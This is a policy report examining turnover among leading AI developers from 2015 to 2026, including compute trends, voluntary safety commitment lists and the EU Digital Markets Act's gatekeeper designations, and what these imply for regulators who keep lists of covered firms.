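OpenAI and DeepMind were still spending heavily on games in 2019. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank at StarCraft II. In February that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs, but initially withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, GPT-2's final training run cost about $50,000, and GPT-3's, a year later, cost $2.1 million.

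A partnership with Microsoft helped to pay for the increase. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a report of $500 million in cloud-computing credits. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3, which it published in May 2020. The formula that the European Commission uses puts the compute at about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP:

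6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, had trained a large language model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft had announced one with 17 billion three months before GPT-3. But OpenAI's GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's model, and its success drew many more companies into the field.

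Several of the new entrants were Chinese. Huawei published PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters, in April 2021. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-supported research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. These numbers make the models look closer to the frontier than they were. Wu Dao 2.0 used only a fraction of its parameters for each word, and BAAI published too little for outsiders to establish the model's training compute. Sevilla and colleagues thought one could reasonably leave PanGu-α out of their class of unusually large models, even though it had more parameters than GPT-3. Baidu came closer to the frontier in December with a 260-billion-parameter model trained with roughly 10^24 FLOP.

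South Korea's Naver and Israel's AI21 Labs also trained models on the scale of GPT-3 in 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia together built a model with 530 billion parameters. In December, DeepMind announced Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on most of the tests used for both models.

OpenAI lost some of its leading researchers in the same period. Six of the GPT-3 paper's authors, including the first two and the last, helped found Anthropic in 2021. The founders knew how to build a frontier model before their company had trained one. Anthropic's rise was harder to spot from outside than any earlier one in this record, because the skill moved with a few people and did not show up in published results.

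### Universities drop out

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories' share of these models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams accounted for roughly 81%, and most of the rest were collaborations. Only one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year came from academia alone.

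The rising cost of training explains much of this. The Toronto team trained its 2012 ImageNet winner on two gaming chips in under six days. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, which compounds to about 80-fold by 2021. That figure spreads the price of the chips over their useful life, and buying the hardware outright costs ten to a hundred times more. At that ratio, the machines for a $2.1 million training run would have cost between $21 million and $210 million, far beyond an ordinary research grant. Developers also run experiments before the final training run, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues think these bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

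ProtT5-XXL, the largest language-style model from an academic-led team, was trained on protein sequences with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It still used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model. To explain the gap between academia and industry, Besiroglu and colleagues also point to a shortage of engineers who can run thousands of chips together, and to academics being more interested in new questions than in pushing a familiar method further.

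But cost doesn't explain everything. A university could easily have afforded to train the original Transformer, yet its authors mostly worked at Google. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) documents that companies' share of deep-learning papers at the main conferences had been rising since 2012, mainly because of the largest technology firms. Companies were hiring researchers as well as buying chips. For example, Kaiming He, who led Microsoft's winning ImageNet team, moved to Facebook in 2016.

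This makes a list of companies a better fit for 2021 than for 2015, when it would have left out universities such as Toronto, Montreal and Oxford. China is a partial exception. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese institutions had trained a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry, and they report that government-backed laboratories such as BAAI had unusually generous funding and compute. A non-profit institute of that kind would also fall outside any rule triggered by revenue.

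### From images and games to language

The type of AI work that defined leadership also changed. In 2015 it was image recognition, and for the next four years the biggest budgets went to game-playing systems. Epoch AI's records contain no game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP after AlphaGo Zero, and language models have dominated at that scale since 2021.

The change is barely visible in compute alone. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was nearly three years older. They also cite rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Together, these figures would mean that the price of compute fell about elevenfold in under three years, much faster than chips were improving. The AlphaGo Zero figure probably reflects public rental prices, which DeepMind did not pay because it used Google's own chips.

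More importantly, AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could attempt almost any task involving text, and OpenAI began selling access to it in 2020. A 2017 law targeting the largest training runs would have covered a Go program that posed almost no danger. One based on ImageNet scores would have relied on a test that the leading developers had largely stopped caring about by 2020.

### How much of the compute one model took

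Kumar and Manning measure concentration by dividing the compute of each year's largest model by that year's total for all released models in Epoch AI's database. GPT-3 accounted for about 46% of the total in 2020. If it used 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, the other tracked models that year used about 3.7 × 10^23 combined. In 2022 the largest model, Google's mathematics model Minerva, accounted for 15%.

| Year | Largest tracked model | Developer | Share of the year's tracked training compute |
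|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 46% |
| 2022 | Minerva | Google | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | about 10% |

At a 46% share, at most two equally large models could have existed, and at 15%, at most six. So by 2022 no model was as far ahead of the rest as GPT-3 had been. But the share did not decline steadily in the later figures, and several large models can belong to one company. Google, for example, built Minerva by further training its own model PaLM. The database also omits secret and obscure models, so the true shares were probably somewhat lower.

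The number of models just behind the leaders grew quickly from 2020 to 2021, while the number at the very top stayed small. Kumar and Manning count seven models released in 2020 with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest, and 19 in 2021. Three models in 2020 and four in 2021 were within a factor of about three of the largest. A trigger set at a tenth of the largest training run would therefore have covered nearly three times as many models in 2021 as in 2020, while one set close to the largest run would have covered a similar number in both years.

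### A list drawn up in December 2015

A regulator's list of the leading AI companies at the end of 2015 would probably have included Google and Microsoft, which had won the last two ImageNet contests, and Facebook and Baidu, which had large, respected laboratories. It might also have included IBM, whose Watson system had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was probably the most famous AI product at the time.

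| Developer | Position in December 2015 | Position at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | Leader | Leader |
| Microsoft | Leader | Leader, through its own models and its investment in OpenAI |
| Facebook (Meta from 2021) | Strong laboratory | Behind, with its largest training run at least six times smaller than the leader's |
| Baidu | Strong laboratory | Near the top by compute, with little influence outside China |
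| IBM | Famous product | No longer near the front |
| OpenAI | Under a month old | Leader |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier | Joint developer of one of the largest models |
| Anthropic | Did not exist | New company with no released model |

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Facebook always trailed the largest training run. It came closest in May 2022, when it was behind by a factor of six.

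Without IBM, the 2015 list has four companies. If the leaders in 2021 were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, two of the four had dropped out in six years, a turnover of 50%. If Baidu still counts as a leader because of its compute, turnover was 25%. The bank list lost about a quarter of its original banks in 15 years, so the AI list changed faster in either case. However, with only four companies, one doubtful case changes turnover by 25 percentage points.

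But turnover counts only departures, so it does not capture the list's worst fault, which would have been leaving out OpenAI, the developer that mattered most in 2020. Naming Microsoft would not have covered OpenAI, because Microsoft had invested in it without taking control. Size would also have been a poor guide. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen found 163 OpenAI publications between 2010 and mid-2023, compared with 14,550 from Microsoft and 10,094 from Google's laboratories other than DeepMind. OpenAI's papers drew far more citations per author, but that became clear only after others had read and used them.

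A regulator that reviewed its list every December would probably have added OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, in time for GPT-3. With the delays built into the bank list, however, data from the end of 2018 would have led to a listing in November 2019 and new duties in January 2021, about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

By December 2021 the same regulator would have had to decide whether to list Anthropic, which had raised $124 million and employed several of the people who built GPT-3. Anthropic had no product or track record of its own, and published results would have given the regulator no reason to list it.

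## Entrants and fallen leaders from 2022 to 2026

A regulator's list at the end of 2021 would have included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that reached far more people than any earlier language model, and investors rushed to fund rivals. OpenAI had taken about four and a half years from its founding to produce GPT-3, but several companies founded after 2021 came close to the leaders in less than half that time. Others soon lost their teams to larger firms or stopped training large models. Meta fell well behind, then recovered much of the ground.

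### Seven entrants

| Company | Start | First leading or near-leading model | Time taken | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 3 years | Leader |
| Inflection (US) | March 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 20 months | Out of the race since March 2024 |
| xAI (US) | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | Part of SpaceX, slipping behind |
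| Moonshot (China) | March 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 28 months | Near the front |
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | Independent, well behind the leaders |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 months | Near the front |
| Z.ai (China) | 2019 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 6 years | Near the front |

Choosing each company's first near-leading model takes judgement, and the choices for Inflection and Mistral rest largely on the companies' own claims. Inflection called its model the second most capable in the world, and Mistral ranked its model second among those that any developer could pay to use. A stricter reader could remove both companies from the table.

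Anthropic is the clearest case of an entrant becoming a leader. It began selling access to its Claude models in March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic did not take first place again until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to the technology site ProPakistani, but it was never far from the top.

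DeepSeek was the entrant that surprised people most. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, started it in July 2023 and financed it through the fund. It released its V3 model at the end of December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 worked through problems step by step almost as well as OpenAI's best public model. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. People who followed Chinese AI had more warning, because DeepSeek's cheap V2 model had set off a price war in China in May 2024.

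Moonshot and Z.ai had been visible for longer. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and was called Zhipu until 2025, had published a large Chinese and English model in 2022. Both companies caught up in July 2025 with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

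Elon Musk's xAI rose quickly and then slowed. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, tied with OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 on Epoch AI's index. Nine months later xAI's best score was 148.9, and the best from any company was 161.3. xAI ranked closer to the top on Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic first in March 2026 with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481.

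Arena's points work like chess ratings. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the expected share of votes it wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would be expected to prefer its answer about 53% of the time. Its 79-point lead over sixth-placed DeepSeek corresponds to 61%. Differences this small are a weak basis for deciding that one company leads and another doesn't.

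### Companies that lost their people to larger ones

On 7 March 2024 Inflection released a model it described as close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's three founders, and most of its staff. Microsoft also paid Inflection a reported $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The rest of the company turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

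Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024 but did not buy its shares, so Inflection continued to exist as a company. Britain's competition authority decided that September that the hiring amounted to a merger, and then cleared it. Officials who keep a list of regulated firms should also watch for such moves. An official who checked only whether Inflection still existed would have kept it on the list and missed that its expertise had moved to Microsoft.

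Two similar deals followed within five months. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and many of his colleagues, and licensed the company's technology. Adept had raised more than $400 million to build AI agents that operate ordinary software, but it never released a model near the frontier. In August Google made the same kind of deal with Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, reportedly paying $2.7 billion. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, returned to Google to help lead its Gemini models.

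By August 2026, Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Google remained a leader without them, but Inflection could not survive as a frontier developer after losing its staff, because it had little else.

Young companies with famous founders and no frontier model are exposed in the same way. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Axios counted four co-founders who left within a year, most recently Lilian Weng, who was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI in 2024, lost its chief executive to Meta. Anthropic looked much like these companies in December 2021, with a celebrated team and plenty of money but no product on the market. A regulator that listed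 every such start-up would have been right to include Anthropic, but the other two have so far not produced a frontier model.

### Retreats in China

Chinese investors and journalists once called six start-ups they expected to challenge ChatGPT the "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Of the six, only Zhipu, now Z.ai, and Moonshot are among the nine best-scoring developers on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026.

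The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked among the best on Arena, ahead of some models from much larger companies. About three months later Lee said 01.AI would stop training the largest models, and it then built business tools around other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine. MiniMax and StepFun still train general models.

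These retreats were voluntary and fairly public, so an attentive regulator could have removed 01.AI within months. A regulator with no reason to check would have kept it, since a start-up that stops training large models rarely has to tell anyone. The FRONTIER Act's rolling test would drop such a firm automatically once its spending fell out of the 36-month window.

### Rich companies that fell behind

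Meta had money, chips and researchers throughout this period. Its Llama 3.1 model of July 2024 came close to the best closed models on many benchmarks, and anyone could download it. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed developers. Meta had entered a specially tuned version on the Arena leaderboard, where it ranked second, but the public version ranked far lower. Meta then postponed the largest Llama 4 model and never released it.

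In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers elsewhere very high pay to join him. Several who joined soon left, Axios reported. Even so, in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time.

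The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 3.3-point gap is roughly equivalent to just under three months of progress. In one year Meta had gone from an embarrassing release to just behind Google. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Meta was among the five developers with the most computing power, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

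A regulator that had removed Meta from its list after Llama 4 would have had to restore it twelve months later. Keeping a firm on the list for a year or two after it falls behind would avoid that, but the firm would have some unnecessary paperwork.

Baidu's decline has lasted longer. In March 2023 it released Ernie Bot, the first ChatGPT rival from a large Chinese technology company. By early 2025 Alibaba and DeepSeek had overtaken it. Baidu made its chatbot free in March 2025 and released the weights of its main models in June, although its chief executive had long argued for keeping them closed. It continues to release new Ernie models, but by June 2026 the four Chinese companies with the best index scores were Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

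Amazon's models have never led on test results. It introduced its Titan models in 2023 and replaced them in December 2024 with the Nova family, which it sold mainly on price. Amazon matters because it supports other developers. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI.

After 2021 Microsoft built its products on OpenAI's models. It released its first large language model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, only in August 2025, under Suleyman. Epoch AI says it knows little about how much computing power Microsoft or Amazon devotes to its own frontier models. Both companies are hard to classify because they own parts of the leading developers and run the data centres that train the leading models, but it is unclear whether they are leading developers themselves.

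### New names and new owners

Some apparent changes in the group are only changes of identity. Google had two leading laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them as Google DeepMind in April 2023. The merger reduced the number of leading laboratories by one but did not change the number of leading companies.

xAI, which develops Grok, merged with Elon Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought the combined business in February 2026. By May 2026 it had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of its two main data centres, and part of the other to Anthropic, a rival AI developer.

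A law that named xAI in 2025 would probably still apply to the laboratory if it also covered successors, as the Telecommunications Act did for the local telephone companies. Without such wording, lawyers could argue about whether xAI's duties had passed to SpaceX. Someone comparing only the names on two lists would wrongly record xAI as an exit and SpaceX as an entry.

### Seven signers in 2023 and sixteen in Seoul

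Governments have published three prominent lists of AI companies since 2022, all of which companies joined by signing. The Biden administration announced the first on 21 July 2023, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency.

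This list was sensible for its date but soon became outdated. Inflection had dropped out of the competition eight months later. Musk had announced xAI nine days before the signing, and DeepSeek was founded the same month. The White House added eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Most of these nine later signers sold products or services built on AI and were not trying to train the most capable general models.

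The British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments from 16 AI companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they set.

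All seven companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They included Inflection, which had lost its chief executive and most of its staff two months earlier. DeepSeek, which had released V2 earlier that month, did not sign. The UK government called the 16 signatories the most significant AI companies in the world, which overstated the importance of several of them and wrongly left out Alibaba.

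The list later grew to 20 when 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organisations on 7 February 2025. By then Lee had said that 01.AI would stop training the largest models. So Inflection and 01.AI had left or were leaving frontier development when they joined the Seoul list.

Only twelve of the 20 signatories had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories among those that had not.

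### Six signers in 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text sets no penalties or timeline.

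The accord's origins explain much of its membership. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, a few days before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch. Huang helped win support among the guests. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed this account to Politico and that Meta declined to comment.

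Two of the six signers are therefore the men who reportedly prepared the text. One ran a company that had only recently rejoined the leading developers. The other's company, Nvidia, sells chips to almost all of them and also trains its own models, but few people would count it among the top developers for those models. These facts don't make the accord a bad one, but nobody chose the signers by measuring their models.

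Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but neither company signed. They might have seen little reason to, since OpenAI and Anthropic, in which they hold large stakes, did sign. Both companies are on the 2023 list but not the 2026 one, and this change doesn't show whether their own models improved or worsened.

No Chinese company signed the accord, which was negotiated over lunch with American executives and was never likely to include DeepSeek or Alibaba. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump described AI as a race with one winner and said he saw no reason to cooperate much with China while the United States led. The two governments had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down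 proposals for closer work on safety.

The signature list has since begun to work like a regulator's list. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that officials from the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 and set a deadline for the companies to have external auditors. The deadline applies to companies that chose to sign, not to Microsoft or Amazon.

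### Comparing the lists with test results

Epoch AI's index is a check on the three lists because it ranks models by results, whoever made them. The table shows the nine developers with the highest-scoring models released up to mid-June 2026, and converts each gap in score into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best score | Approximate lag | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
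|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | Under a month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 155.1 | 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 7 months | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7 months | No | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 8 months | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 10 months | No | No | No |
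| xAI | 148.9 | 11 months | No | Yes | Yes, as SpaceX |

All nine are within the one-year lag that Brundage and colleagues allow for a frontier system. The July 2023 signers include four of them, the Seoul signers six and the 2026 signers five. But the Seoul list also had ten names outside the nine, so it was much more over-inclusive than the others.

The scores are estimates with wide margins. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro, the top model, between 158.4 and 170.3, and Google's best model in the table between 152.5 and 163.0, so the ranges overlap. Companies also release models at different times. Google's entry dates from February 2026, and Google has since released stronger models that put it level with OpenAI and Anthropic again. The table covers only one month, and a regulator's annual list would have the same limitation.

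The California report of March 2025 listed eight developers of noteworthy models, and seven of those developers are in this table. It left out Moonshot and Z.ai, whose first near-leading models came out four months later, so even this carefully chosen list needed an update within the year.

### Measuring turnover

Three of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are missing from the 2026 accord, a turnover of 43% in three years and two months. The two lists include nine companies in total, and four are on both: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

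To compare this with lists covering other periods, it helps to convert turnover into a yearly rate. If a share *s* of the original names remains after *n* years, the steady yearly loss that would produce the same result is

1 − *s*^(1/*n*)

For the White House lists, *s* is 4/7 and *n* is about 3.2, which gives 16% a year.

| Earlier list | Later list | Missing from the later list | Turnover | Yearly rate |
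|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global banks, 2011 | 2026 | 7 of 29 | 24% | 2% |
| Leading AI developers, December 2015 | End of 2021 | 1 or 2 of 4 | 25% or 50% | 5% or 11% |
| White House signers, July 2023 | September 2026 | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16% |
| Same, counting only Inflection as an exit | September 2026 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 5% |

The 16% figure is too high because it counts Amazon and Microsoft, which dropped off the signature list by declining to sign. Only Inflection stopped trying to build frontier models. Counting only its exit lowers the yearly rate to about 5%, which is more than twice the rate for banks but no higher than the lower estimate for 2015 to 2021. With seven companies, a single one can change the result a lot, so none of these rates deserves much weight on its own.

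Measured turnover depends just as much on the starting list. Of the 16 companies that had joined the first White House commitments by July 2024, 11 did not sign in 2026, a turnover of 69%. But Nvidia, which looks like a newcomer when compared with the original seven, was already among the 16. The only 2026 signatory not among them was xAI, which signed under its owner's name.

Turnover also excludes entry, which was the larger change from 2022 to 2026. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, three of the nine developers in the table of scores, did not exist at the end of 2022. Anthropic existed but had not released a model.

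### A stable core and a changing edge

Individual models lose the lead quickly. The top model on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. No model since GPT-4 has led for as long as four months.

Most of those changes left the same company in the lead. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 led in August 2025, and six later models raised the best score by the following April. Five were OpenAI's, and the other was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led for a few weeks in November and December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took first place in June 2026. In total, the leading model changed seven times and the leading company three times, always among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

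The last of these changes was very small. When Fable 5 came out, Epoch AI scored it one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, but a later version of the scores puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead. Business opinion swings more than the scores. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, then Google as the laboratory to beat, then Anthropic as in control by spring. A law that covers all three companies doesn't need to follow these swings.

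Google has been a leader in every year since 2015, and OpenAI since about 2019. Anthropic joined them in 2024. None of the three has dropped out since then, although that is less than three years. The group behind them changes much faster. Meta fell back and returned, xAI rose and then slowed, Mistral and Inflection came close to the leaders and then fell behind, and four Chinese companies joined the group between late 2024 and mid-2025.

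Ball and Ramakrishnan were therefore right that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They were writing about American law, and their claim holds up well for American developers. Suppose a regulator in July 2023 had listed the American companies training their own leading models. By December 2026 it would have needed only to remove Inflection and add xAI. Two changes in more than three years are too many for a slow legislature, but an agency that reviewed its list every year could easily make them.

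The claim is much weaker for a government that wants to cover every developer near the frontier, as the EU does for any model sold there. A worldwide list from the same date would also have needed to add Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and to add Mistral and probably later remove it. That is about eight changes in under three and a half years, or more than two a year. Chinese developers were easy to overlook partly because the size of their businesses was a poor guide to the quality of their models. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

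Turnover among the leading developers may slow. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's computing power, which would make it harder for a start-up to rent enough to catch them. But the same reasoning would have ruled out DeepSeek in 2023, when it was a hedge fund's side project.

The bank regulators' timetable, which leaves two years between data and duties, is too slow even for gradual change among the leading developers. Inflection qualified on its 2023 record, so its duties would have begun in January 2026, 22 months after Microsoft hired its staff. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so it would enter the data at the end of that year and the list in November 2026. Its duties would begin in January 2028, almost three years after it became a leading developer.

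## What the EU's gatekeeper designations show about lists of firms

The EU's timetable for regulating large technology companies is faster than the bank regulators' timetable for banks. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a company must usually meet the thresholds for three years, after which it must normally comply within about ten months. The Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers, such as Google's search engine or Apple's App Store. Its purpose is fair competition, not safety. For example, a gatekeeper must let users move their data to a rival service. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing to comply.

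### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires the European Commission to designate as a gatekeeper any company that provides at least one "core platform service" and satisfies three conditions. The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service: search engines, social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, online advertising and "online intermediation services", which include app stores and marketplaces. Each condition has numerical thresholds, and the Act presumes that a company that meets them satisfies the condition.

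| Condition | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway through which businesses reach their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
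| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | The same user figures in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which must decide within 45 working days of receiving complete information. If the company does not notify, the Commission can designate it using the information it has. The decision names the company and lists each of its services that counts as a gateway. The company then has six months to make those services comply with the Act.

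A company can also accept that it meets the figures but argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. It must send these arguments with its notification. The Commission can accept or reject them within the 45 days, or open an investigation that it should try to finish within five months.

The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation that it aims to finish within 12 months. It looks at the company's size, its users, its data advantages, and how hard it is for customers to leave. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers.

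The Commission can designate a company that is about to become entrenched only through an investigation, because the numerical test looks back over three years. It may then impose only the duties in the Act that are needed to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. It has not yet designated any company on this basis.

Gatekeeper designations have no fixed end date. The Commission can amend or withdraw one at any time if the facts change substantially. It must review every gatekeeper at least every three years and look for new ones at least once a year. Checking for newcomers more often than for departures would suit AI, where entries changed the group of leading developers more than exits did between 2022 and 2026.

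Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can revise how companies count their users, but only the EU's legislators can change the gatekeeper thresholds. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Seven companies in three years

On 5 September 2023, the European Commission designated the first six gatekeepers, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance (TikTok's Chinese owner), and listed 22 of their services. It added Apple's iPadOS in April 2024, and that May Booking, which runs the travel site Booking.com, became the seventh gatekeeper. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven gatekeepers and 23 services at the end of 2025, after one service was removed. Two cloud services joined the list on 8 December 2026, making 25.

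| Service | Start of the process | Designation | Duties apply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 22 services | Notifications, July 2023 | September 2023 | March 2024 | 8 months |
| iPadOS | Investigation, September 2023 | April 2024 | October 2024 | 14 months |
| Booking.com | Notification, March 2024 | May 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Investigation, November 2025 | December 2026 | June 2027 | 19 months |

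No company has left the list in the more than three years since the original six were designated. Over almost the same period, the list of companies that signed the White House commitments lost between 14% and 43% of its names, depending on how one counts exits. The Act is designed to produce a stable list. A company must normally have kept a very large number of users for three years before it qualifies, which normally excludes companies that rise and fall quickly. The lack of turnover is good evidence that search engines and app stores are durable businesses, but weak evidence that officials could keep track of a faster-changing industry.

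The three-year test can also delay the designation of a company whose strong position is not in doubt. Booking said in July 2023 that the pandemic's damage to its business had kept it below the thresholds, and eight months later it notified the Commission that it met them. Meta fell behind in AI in 2025 and recovered in 2026. If an AI law had a similar test, requiring a near-leading model in each of three consecutive years, that one bad year would keep Meta off the list until early 2029.

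### Services that met the figures and stayed off the list

The Commission has often accepted that a service meets the figures without being an important gateway.

| Decision | Services | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's web browser | Decided within 45 working days |
| February 2024 | Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Investigation of about five months |
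| May 2024 | The advertising services of X and TikTok | Decided within 45 working days |
| October 2024 | X's social network | Investigation of about five months |
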